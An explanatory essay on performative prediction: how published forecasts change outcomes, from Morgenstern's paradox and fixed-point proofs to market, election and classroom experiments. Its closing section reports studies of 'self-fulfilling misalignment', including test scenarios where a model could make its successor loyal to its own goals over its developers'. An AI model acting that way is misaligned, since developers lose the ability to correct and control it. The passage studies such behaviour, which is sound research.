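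Considering both outcomes also doesn't show how probable each is. If a plan succeeds nine times in ten, a manager who gives equal attention to success and failure may end up too pessimistic. In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) recommend that scenario writers separate how easy a scenario is to imagine from the evidence for it, for instance by marking which details come from observations, which come from a model, and which are only there to make the scene concrete. They did not test this proposal, but it directly addresses the source of the error.

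The *premortem*, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein in 2007, is a version of the same remedy for teams. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to suppose that the project has already failed badly, and each member spends a few minutes writing down why. They then read out their reasons and look for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein argued that this also makes it easier for people to voice doubts, because they have been asked to find problems.

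In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they took it as certain, whether it lay in the past or the future. They didn't test whether the reasons were correct. Their study therefore doesn't show that imagining a failure as already certain makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it, although advocates often make that claim, which goes back to the study.

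A later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself. Students assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university, and those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement if people were overconfident, as planners often are. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show which students' confidence was more accurate.

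A premortem may be more useful for changing a plan than for estimating how likely it is to succeed. If the family at the kitchen table imagines having missed their flight and asks why, someone may think of a mislaid passport, which they had left out of their model of traffic and queues. Picturing the search for it may lead them to overestimate how often passports go missing. But they can also put the passports by the door that evening, which lowers the actual risk.

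## Can a forecast be right once its subject reacts to it?

When the family put their passports by the door, they lower the risk they had estimated, so their estimate is out of date. This doesn't matter to them, because they wanted to catch the flight rather than to predict whether they would. A public forecaster has a harder task, because people hear the forecast, react to it, and then compare it with what happens.

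### Morgenstern's doubt

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast could not be right once the economy reacted to it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he held that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast invalid.

Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes. Holmes is fleeing from London to Dover by train, and his enemy Moriarty can hire a faster one. Holmes expects Moriarty to wait for him at Dover, so he gets off early, at Canterbury, and escapes. But a cleverer Moriarty would have predicted this and stopped at Canterbury. A Holmes who predicted that would have stayed on to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern concluded that more thought could not end the chain, and that one of them would have to break it with an arbitrary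 decision.

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones. They studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers base their expectations partly on the published forecast. In another 1954 paper, Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can win votes for the leader (a bandwagon effect) or for the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). All three concluded that at least one forecast would come true if published, provided the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), Grunberg and Modigliani inferred that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction.

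### Why a continuous response has a fixed point

To prove this for a single event, suppose that the response function f is continuous, so the true probability never jumps as the forecast changes. The forecast p and the true probability f(p) both lie between 0 and 1. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, which is how far the true probability exceeds the forecast. Then g(0) = f(0), which can't be negative, and g(1) = f(1) − 1, which can't be positive. Since g is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point f(p) = p.

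Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same argument as a drawing. Any line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts that contain several numbers, such as the chances of five candidates.

If either condition fails, there may be no correct forecast. If wage and price rises always pushed inflation one percentage point above whatever rate the central bank forecast, no forecast could be right. The proof doesn't apply there because inflation has no upper limit. The dam operator had no correct forecast because her 5% rule made the flood risk jump.

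As an example of the theorem, suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home when she looks safe and turn out in force when she looks beaten, so that announcing a chance p of her winning makes her actual chance f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast of 50% is correct, as it was for the wheat glut, because p = 0.5 solves p = 0.9 − 0.8p. A pollster who announces 90% reduces her chance to 18%, and announcing 18% instead raises it to about 76%, which resembles Morgenstern's endless chain.

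In this case, repeatedly updating the forecast also leads to the answer. Suppose the pollster could measure the true probability after each announcement and announce that number next time. Each round would multiply the forecast's difference from 50% by −0.8, so the forecast would alternate between too high and too low, and an initial error of 40 points would shrink to about 4 after ten rounds. This works whenever the slope of f stays between −1 and 1 by some margin, and f then has only one fixed point. With f(p) = 1 − p, the same pollster would alternate between 90% and 10% forever, although 50% would still be correct.

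### When several forecasts are correct

A rising response function can have more than one fixed point, as in the earlier case of the newspaper and the bank. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a version without a sudden jump, in which a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and the true probability of one is

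f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct.

The three fixed points differ in what happens when the newspaper's forecast is slightly off. Close to a fixed point, an error in the forecast changes the true probability by that error times the slope of f, which is 0.4 at the lowest fixed point, 1.225 at the middle one and 0.64 at the highest. If the newspaper prints 12% instead of 10%, the true risk is about 10.9%, so a revised forecast will be closer to 10%. If it prints 62% instead of 60%, the true risk is about 62.4%, so revising the forecast moves it further from 60%. Ten revisions take it to 73%, and twenty take it to 89%. Starting from 58%, twenty revisions would bring it down to 10%.

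Readers would have trouble noticing this drift. A forecast of 62% is off by only 0.4 percentage points, less than the 12% forecast. The newspaper could therefore look very accurate at every step while its revisions raised the risk of a run on the bank from 62% to 89%.

The editor can't use accuracy to decide which of the correct forecasts to publish. Choosing 10% for the depositors' sake would not be a lie, because the forecast is true once readers have seen it. Oesterheld and colleagues want predictors either to choose good fixed points over bad ones or, ideally, not to consider their influence on the world at all. But with this response function, a newspaper still affects the outcome even if it ignores its influence. If it prints whatever readers expected beforehand, rumour determines which of the three forecasts it publishes.

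### What the forecaster has to know

In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg put the 1954 result more cautiously, writing that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct public prediction exists "conceptually". Palacio-Vera points out that to find it, forecasters need to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe them.

Suppose the candidate would have a 70% chance if nobody published a forecast, and that half of the voters ignore the pollster. Her chance is then roughly halfway between 0.7 and 0.9 − 0.8p, which is her chance if every voter trusts a published forecast of p. That gives 0.8 − 0.4p. If the pollster announces 50%, which would have been correct with a fully trusting public, her chance is 60%. The correct forecast is now about 57%, and it would change if the public's trust in the pollster changed.

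Small forecasting errors can have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 paper in which Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's analysis to farm prices, which tend to swing because growers choose how much to produce before they know the selling price. With perfect public forecasts and a stable market, the swings shrank and the price approached its equilibrium, but with imperfect forecasts the price never reached equilibrium.

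Palacio-Vera's own model leaves more room for correct forecasts because people in it revise their expectations after each mistake. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors joining a run. With enough hermits, the group settles into a stable pattern. A forecaster who can predict that pattern privately can then also predict it publicly, even without knowing how many people believe the forecast. When everyone is a tracker, a public forecast can come true if they all believe it, even when nobody could have made a correct private one. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility.

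Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, found that even if everyone believes the forecaster, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. The result comes from a model of an economy whose traders face uncertainty, and it can hold even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

In 1977 the economist David Kreps published an example about market prices that shows how data can cause this kind of trouble. In a version adapted to forecasts, a crop's price differs between wet and dry years if some traders don't know the weather, but is the same if everyone knows it. If a forecaster publishes a different price for each kind of year, she reveals the weather, so the prices turn out to be the same. If she publishes one price for both, the traders learn nothing and the prices differ. Even a tiny difference between her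 forecasts reveals the weather completely, so the response jumps when the difference disappears, and the 1954 proof doesn't apply.

Whole numbers cause a similar problem. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon had applied a theorem about continuous quantities to votes, which come only in whole numbers. Suppose that in a village of 101 voters, a candidate gets 51 votes if the pollster forecasts 50 or fewer, and 50 votes if the pollster forecasts more. No forecast of her vote is exactly right, although a forecast of 50 is wrong by only one vote. Every forecast also picks the wrong winner, because that one vote decides the election.

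### A box that does the opposite

A yes-or-no prediction can't be a compromise like 50%. A box with a red light and a green light could ask someone to type in which light will come on, then turn on the other one. Philosophers call such a machine a *counterpredictive device*, and a beginner could program one.

The box raises a puzzle about determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew the laws and the position and motion of every particle could calculate the whole future. Such an intelligence should be able to predict what the box will do, yet any prediction the box receives will turn out false. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven used a version of this puzzle to argue that some human behaviour is unpredictable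 in principle, however much the predictor knows.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the puzzle to two equations. A predictor has to write down 0 or 1 at a set time, and a second system will later choose 0 or 1. If P is the prediction and A is the action, the predictor succeeds when

P = A.

But the second system sees the prediction and does the opposite, so

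A = not-P.

Together these give P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The contradiction arises because the second system receives the prediction and is set up to defy it. It doesn't require a human being or free will. If the predictor hides its answer from the second system, that system has nothing to react to and the prediction can be right. If the second system always does what the prediction says, then A = P and either prediction would be correct.

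Rummens and Cuypers explain the paradox by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. An *external* predictor stands outside the universe, so its predictions don't affect anything in it. An *embedded* predictor is part of the world it predicts, so its predictions have effects there. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both the embedded predictor's prediction and the event it is trying to predict. The two may match, but determinism doesn't guarantee it. The external predictor's prediction is separate from that universe, so it can take whatever value matches the event.

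Suppose the embedded predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. It will then print 0, and the second system will do 1. An external observer can compute this, and so can the predictor, but if the predictor printed 1, the second system would do 0. More information wouldn't help, because the predictor already has all the relevant information.

The predictor's projections are still correct, as they were at the dam. "If I print 0, the action will be 1" and "if I print 1, the action will be 0" are both true, and the predictor can publish them as long as the second system reacts only to the printed digit. But if the second system could read the predictor's memory, it could do the opposite of whatever the predictor expected, even if the predictor kept its answer to itself.

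Rummens and Cuypers go further and suggest that an equation of the form P = f(P) will generally have no solution. That seems too pessimistic. A system choosing between 0 and 1 can respond to a prediction in only four ways: always do 0, always do 1, do what the prediction says, or do the opposite. Only the last makes every prediction wrong. With many possible outcomes and a response function chosen at random, the chance that at least one prediction is correct is about 63%. Real responses aren't random, though, and anyone who wants to defeat a predictor can build a box that does the opposite of what it predicts.

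### Would a faster predictor succeed?

A predictor might try to anticipate the box's reaction by secretly working out what would follow its first answer, then what would follow if it announced that result instead, and so on. Rummens and Cuypers consider three cases. If each step takes both sides some time, the faster side wins, and that could always be the box. If both are infinitely fast, the answer flips between 0 and 1 without settling. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can win by withholding its answer until the box has no time left to react.

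They rule out waiting until the last instant by setting a deadline for the prediction, because they don't think a statement made that late is much of a prediction. Such a statement can still be useful. Broadcasters can publish an exit poll when voting ends without any risk that voters will react to it, but a campaign would have needed the forecast sooner to change its plans.

Speed matters more in Scriven's original version, which has no box reading a printed answer. His agent has the same information and abilities as the predictor, works out the prediction independently, and then does the opposite. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson objected that Scriven can't assume both have everything they need, because they can't both have enough time. To finish, the predictor has to work through the agent's calculation, which includes the predictor's own. If working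 through someone's calculation takes longer than the calculation itself, each of them needs more time than the other. Either might still succeed against a slower opponent.

Rummens and Cuypers reject explanations based on speed and think the two versions have the same structure. They are right about the box, which hardly calculates. But Scriven's agent has to calculate, so Lewis and Richardson's objection still seems to count against Scriven.

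### Missing facts or a loop?

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) asks whether anyone inside a deterministic universe could have the knowledge that Laplace imagined. In Newton's physics, the future follows only from the *total* state of the world. However many facts predictors have collected, the pull of a body they haven't noticed could change what happens next. To deduce the future, they would also have to know that nothing else exists, and they can't deduce that from any collection of local facts. In Einstein's special relativity, an event here one second from now can depend on things up to 300,000 kilometres away, and no signal from the most distant of them could have reached us yet.

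This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist inside the universe, but it doesn't explain why predictions typed into the box fail. Anyone can foresee what the box will do when somebody else types in a prediction, without knowing the state of distant galaxies. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst makes a related point about attributing the failure to imprecise measurement. An engineer could build a box that turns on the green light whenever a lever is anywhere within a wide range, so that imperfect measurements would be good enough.

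Ismael explains the box's success differently. Any calculation of which light will come on has to include the prediction itself, so predictors would need to know their prediction before making it. She notes that such a loop can also make mistakes impossible. A machine can't correctly answer "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", but any answer it displays to "What answer are you about to display?" will be correct.

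Dorst asks why Laplace's intelligence and a working box can't exist in the same universe, and proposes a more radical answer. On the view Dorst defends, the laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including the future, and a predictor can't know them if it is going to meet such a box. The example of the predictor that prints 0 suggests that the box doesn't require this ignorance, because that predictor could know all the laws and still print the wrong digit. Dorst's question is more pressing if the box receives the predictor's sincere conclusion.

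Dorst reports that Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the solution has to do with the paradox's similarity to Alan Turing's proof about the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Suppose someone claims to have a program that always gives the right answer. A critic can write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. It runs for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it won't. The first program must be wrong about the second, so no program can be right about every program.

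The two arguments have the same structure, since both use the predictor's answer to make that answer false. In both, a bystander can also be right, because the critic's program is only sure to defeat the program it consults. But the box doesn't depend on any limit to what computers can calculate, since its behaviour is very easy to calculate. Ismael makes a similar point against the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to explain why people can't foresee their own decisions. Someone who could solve the halting problem would still have to give the box an answer, and the box would still do the opposite.

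### Forecasts that are right on average

Choosing at random offers a way out of Morgenstern's chain. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann, returns to Holmes and Moriarty. It gives Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and zero if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Moriarty then does best to choose Dover with probability 60%, and Holmes does best to choose Canterbury with probability 60%. Under these strategies, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. If a newspaper printed both sets of odds, neither man would gain by changing his plan.

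A forecaster can also choose her forecasts at random when the subject's reaction isn't random. Suppose a new version of the box accepts a probability for green. It turns on the green light if the number is 50% or less, and the red light if the number is higher. No single forecast is correct. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 50% and 50.1%, the green light will come on about half the time, which matches her average forecast. After each toss she knows which light will come on, but if she forecast that light with certainty, the box would turn on the other one.

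Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can always achieve accuracy of this kind. The response function can have any number of jumps, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits. The forecaster doesn't need to know the function, which removes the most demanding requirement of the 1954 results. But she needs to make many forecasts and observe the outcome of each, and the response function has to stay the same while she learns.

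Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published one suitable method in 2005, which uses the forecaster's past errors. For each number she might announce, she adds up outcome minus forecast over all earlier rounds, giving more weight to rounds in which she announced a similar number. A positive total means that forecasts near that number have been too low. If the total at 100% is zero or positive, she announces 100%. Otherwise, if the total at 0% is zero or negative, she announces 0%. If neither holds, the total is positive at 0% and negative at 100%. Because she chose weights that vary smoothly, the total is zero at some number in between, and she announces that number. The 1954 argument therefore applies to her own record, even if the public's response jumps.

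After n rounds, the forecaster makes a new forecast by picking one of those rounds at random and using the rule she followed then. The upper bound on her error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

Perdomo counts forecasts as accurate if they pass a set of tests, each of which checks that a weighted average of outcome minus forecast is close to zero. Equal weights test only whether forecasts are right on average. Other weights can test high and low forecasts separately, or forecasts for different groups of people. This method covers tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster with the coin would immediately fail a test that looked only at forecasts of exactly 50%, since the green light comes on every time she announces that number.

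Perdomo also shows that passing these tests is not enough. In his example, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a slightly higher number, she can get as close to perfect as she likes on every continuous test by bringing the two numbers closer together. But the event remains about as uncertain as a coin toss. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) is about 0.25, practically the worst any forecast can do here. If she always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the average squared error would be only 0.01.

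She might never discover this from her own results. Perdomo proves that forecasts that pass a suitable set of tests are *performatively stable*, which means that no rival in a chosen comparison group would have had a smaller squared error on the same outcomes. Always forecasting 0% would have done much worse on those outcomes, because the event happened half the time, but if she had announced 0%, the outcomes would have been different. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

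An average squared error of 0.25 is the best any forecaster can do against the box that accepts probabilities, so that score doesn't always mean she missed a better forecast. The tests give nearly perfect results in both cases, so she can't use them to tell whether a better forecast is available. To find out, she would have to announce a very different forecast and see what happened.

Even the squared error doesn't always determine which forecast to choose. In Perdomo's example, always announcing 100% makes the event happen 99% of the time, which again gives an average squared error of 0.01. Perdomo notes that the score could also reward a particular outcome, but then somebody has to decide which outcome the forecaster should bring about.

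## How much do published forecasts change what happens?

Perdomo's forecaster can move an event's probability almost anywhere by announcing a different number. Few real audiences react that strongly. The slope of the response function measures the strength of their reaction. If the slope is 0.1, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by only one. A forecast far from the fixed point can still be close to the resulting probability if the slope is close to 1.

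To estimate how much a published forecast changes the outcome, researchers have to vary the forecast while keeping everything else the same. Comparing published forecasts with outcomes doesn't isolate this effect, because good forecasters give high probabilities to events that were already likely. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that randomly assign people to see different forecasts, some of them false.

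### Prices that depend on forecasts

Economists can also build a small market and choose its response function themselves. In a *learning-to-forecast experiment*, participants predict a price many times over, and a computer calculates each new price from the average of their predictions. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, divided 78 people in Amsterdam into 13 markets of six and paid them according to their accuracy. The participants didn't know the rule that set the price. In some markets it was

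price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60),

as in a farm market, where growers who expect a high price produce more and so push the price down. In the others it was

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60),

as in a stock market, where investors who expect a high price buy more and push it up. The computer also added a small random shock each time.

Both rules have the same single fixed point, 60, and are equally steep. But if the average forecast is 70, the price is about 50.5 in the falling market and 69.5 in the rising one. Forecasters who said 70 in the falling market can see that they were off by almost 20 points. In the rising market they were off by only half a point, although 70 is just as far from the fixed point.

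Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) reported in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* that prices in the falling markets converged quickly. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and Almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*, adds that the price typically reached 60 within five or six rounds, while the participants still disagreed. In the rising markets, the six forecasts were close together after two or three rounds, but around the wrong price, and the market price then swung around 60 without settling.

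Some of this difference comes from arithmetic. Suppose everyone first forecasts 70, then moves each new forecast 65% of the way from their last forecast to the last price, a rule that Hommes includes in a model of these markets. In the falling market, the next two average forecasts are about 57.3 and 60.7. In the rising market, the next forecast is 69.7, and after ten rounds it is still above 67.

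The rising market also rewards trend-following. If most participants expect a price increase to continue, their forecasts make it continue, so others have reason to copy them. In the falling market, forecasts of a higher price lower the price, so trend-followers soon learn to stop.

Hommes describes a related experiment in which participants forecast the price of a share. They knew its average dividend and the interest rate, and could have used these to calculate that it was worth 60. Some markets included computerized traders that always traded as if the price would return to 60, which kept it from moving very far from that value. In a market without them, the price rose above 900, then crashed after reaching a limit of 1,000 that the experimenters had set.

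These experiments show what a steep response does, but not how steep the response is in real markets, because the experimenters chose the slope. Hommes also fitted a model with trend-followers to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and concluded that trend-followers had amplified the internet bubble of the late 1990s. The fit is suggestive, but there was only one such bubble, and nobody can rerun it with different expectations.

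A mistaken forecast may have briefly moved real markets on the night of the 2018 US elections. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, describe how the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, which they lost. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Traders may have been copying the forecast, or they may have misread the same partial counts themselves.

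### An upside-down chart

People often treat a popularity ranking as a forecast of what they will like. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested how far a false ranking could become true because people saw it. Their 12,207 participants visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Once early visitors had established an order of popularity, Salganik and Watts reversed it for some later visitors, giving the most popular song the download count of the least popular, and so on. Other visitors continued to see the true counts.

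For most songs, the false popularity became real. Songs that Salganik and Watts had moved up the chart attracted more downloads, and songs they had moved down attracted fewer. But the very best songs, judged by what people chose when they saw no download counts, eventually regained their popularity. The false chart also led people to download fewer songs overall, presumably because it directed them to songs they didn't like.

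A likely reason for the recovery is that a song's popularity affected whether people tried it, but not whether they downloaded it after listening. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) concluded this in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* after reanalysing data on 14,000 users of such a site.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of visitors try the song at the top of the chart and 5% try the one at the bottom. Of the visitors who try each song, 40% download the best one and 5% download the worst. After the swap, 5% × 40% = 2% of visitors download the best song from the bottom of the chart and 30% × 5% = 1.5% download the worst song from the top, so the best song will slowly catch up. For two middling songs, suppose the download rates among those who try them are 20% and 10%. If 8% of visitors try the better song in its new, lower place and 20% try the other,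 then 1.6% of visitors download the better song and 2% download the other, so the false order lasts.

Recovery can also speed itself up. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* considers a group in which many people choose the most popular option but a substantial number resist and choose the best one. Each person who resists makes the best option a little more popular, which gives the next person more reason to choose it.

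A single false vote can have a lasting effect too. In 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues published an experiment with more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing website. As soon as a comment appeared, they gave it a false up-vote, a false down-vote or no vote. The false up-vote raised a comment's final score by about 25% on average. The false down-vote attracted further down-votes, but according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* (2016), it also attracted enough up-votes to cancel them out.

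### Election forecasts and turnout

A poll estimates each candidate's share of the vote. Since about 2008, American news outlets have also published each candidate's probability of winning, which is usually much further from 50% than the vote share. In a hypothetical example from Westwood and colleagues, a candidate with a projected 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning.

In a survey experiment, 4,151 members of a national panel read about an imaginary Senate race and saw a candidate's projected vote share, chance of winning, or both. People who saw the projected share of 55% expected their candidate to get 56.5% of the vote. People who saw the 87% chance of winning instead expected 64.6%. Nearly 9% of those who saw only a probability gave roughly that number as their estimate of the vote share, which suggests that they had confused the two. About 93% of people said they would vote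 whichever numbers they saw, but they didn't have to follow through.

Westwood and colleagues made voting costly by having 1,171 people play an election game for money. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. In each of five rounds, players saw a randomly generated vote share projection and probability of winning for their team, then decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't.

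Players voted less often when the result looked certain. A probability 20 points from even, such as 70% or 30%, reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.1. A probability 40 points from even reduced it by 6.9 points.

Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the projected vote share, but the shares ranged only from 40% to 60%, which made an effect harder to detect. The estimated effects per percentage point were similar, at 0.13 for the share and 0.17 for the probability. Probabilities had more influence mainly because they were further from 50%. At these rates, a share of 55% would reduce voting by less than one point and a probability of 87% by about six. Players saw both numbers at once, though, so the game doesn't show how they would have reacted to a vote share alone.

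Lower turnout changes the winner only if it affects the two sides differently. Suppose 51 of every 100 eligible voters prefer the leading candidate, 49 prefer her opponent, and 60% of each group normally vote. If a confident forecast reduces turnout by 3.4 percentage points in both groups, she still wins, about 28.9 votes to 27.7. If it reduces turnout only among her supporters, she loses, about 29.4 votes to 28.9.

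In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the leading team's players reacted more than the others. They suggest that forecasts may still have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Wisconsin by 0.8, so a small effect could have mattered. But many people vote out of habit or duty and never look at a forecast, so the effect on a real election is probably smaller than in the game.

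Evidence from real elections varies widely. Voters in some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the likely winner. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), Rebecca Morton and colleagues estimated the effect of this practice by studying a reform that ended it. Westwood and colleagues report their estimate as a 12-point drop in turnout when people voted after the exit polls. That is probably close to an upper limit for forecasts, since an exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast made weeks earlier. When American television networks announced a winner before voting had ended in the western states, turnout there fell only slightly.

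Campaigners have also tried telling people that a race is close. Westwood and colleagues cite experiments in which this message raised turnout among people reached by telephone but had no detectable effect when sent on a postcard. Many recipients may never have read the postcard, so its lack of effect doesn't prove that the message was ineffective.

It is less clear whether forecasts help the leader, as in Simon's bandwagon effect, or the trailing candidate, as in his underdog effect. Morton and colleagues found that people who voted after the French exit polls were more likely to back the expected winner. Some may have changed their minds, but the same pattern would appear if the loser's supporters had stayed at home. In laboratory elections reported by David Levine and Thomas Palfrey in 2007, supporters of the less popular option voted at higher rates, which is an underdog effect. A pollster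 therefore can't assume that the response function rises or falls without knowing something about the election.

### What teachers expect of their pupils

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment on forecasts about individual people. They had told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress, but they had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. By the end of the year, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen about four points more than those of the other children. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest year groups, where it was about 15 and 10 points.

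Their book, *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, persuaded many readers that teachers' expectations largely determine how well children do. But *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that Rosenthal tried to repeat the result at another school soon afterwards and found no benefit. Only slightly more than a third of all replications found one. Even fewer would have done so if expectations had no effect, so this record fits a real effect that is too small for most studies to detect reliably.

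Jussim and Harber (2005) reached that conclusion in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* after reviewing 35 years of research. They put the typical effect at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 points, raising a teacher's expectation by one standard deviation would then raise the pupil's score by 1.5 to 3 points. In a book chapter, *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim argues that even the original study's numbers, taken at face value, show only weak and short-lived effects.

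Teachers' expectations do predict pupils' results quite well. But a teacher who expects a pupil to do well has usually seen the pupil's work, and *Teacher Expectations*, another of Jussim's chapters, attributes most of the match to teachers judging their pupils accurately. Choosing pupils at random in 1968 was valuable because it ruled out this explanation.

False forecasts also influence teachers less when they already know their pupils. In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 experiments on expectations and IQ. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points, and it was larger when teachers had known their pupils for two weeks or less before hearing the forecast. Teachers who had known a child longer had little reason to believe a test given by a stranger.

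A small effect could still matter if it built up over the years. If a pupil gained 0.1 standard deviations each year and kept all of it, 12 years of high expectations would add 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points. If half of the accumulated gain faded each year, the total would never exceed 0.2 standard deviations. Jussim and Harber found that the effects do not build up much and may be more likely to fade than to accumulate.

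The same average can also come from very different effects on individuals. An average effect of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that every pupil changes slightly, or that one in ten changes by a full standard deviation and the rest don't change. Jussim and Harber think that powerful effects may occur among pupils from stigmatized groups. If so, the small average is weak evidence that the kind of prejudice that worried Merton does little harm.

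### AI systems trained on predictions about AI

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and developers then train it further to act as an assistant. The collection includes novels and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Researchers call an AI system *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some worry about *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model learns from these novels and papers how an AI is expected to behave, and then behaves that way when told that it is an AI.

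Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training several models that differed mainly in what they had learned about AI. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most documents about AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

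Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in most of the questions. They took the rest of the questions from a textbook and wrote no documents to match them. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

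| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, and the results on the textbook questions show that the model wasn't just remembering particular stories. Documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the others. The better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment is the improvement after Tice and colleagues removed text about AI. But their filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the improvement doesn't show that gloomy predictions were responsible for the misalignment.

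Besides making predictions, the artificial documents explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so a model could have learned from them which action was better and why. Training a model this way would be useful, but it differs from a forecast that comes true because someone expects it to. Tice and colleagues also could not afford to train each version several times, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

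They then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with added documents about misaligned AI now also chose it less often than the ordinary model, the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour that it has already learned to represent.

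In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same idea on a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers made three versions of the model after its main training. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and gave the third no extra documents. They then trained all three to reason through math and programming problems, with no safety training.

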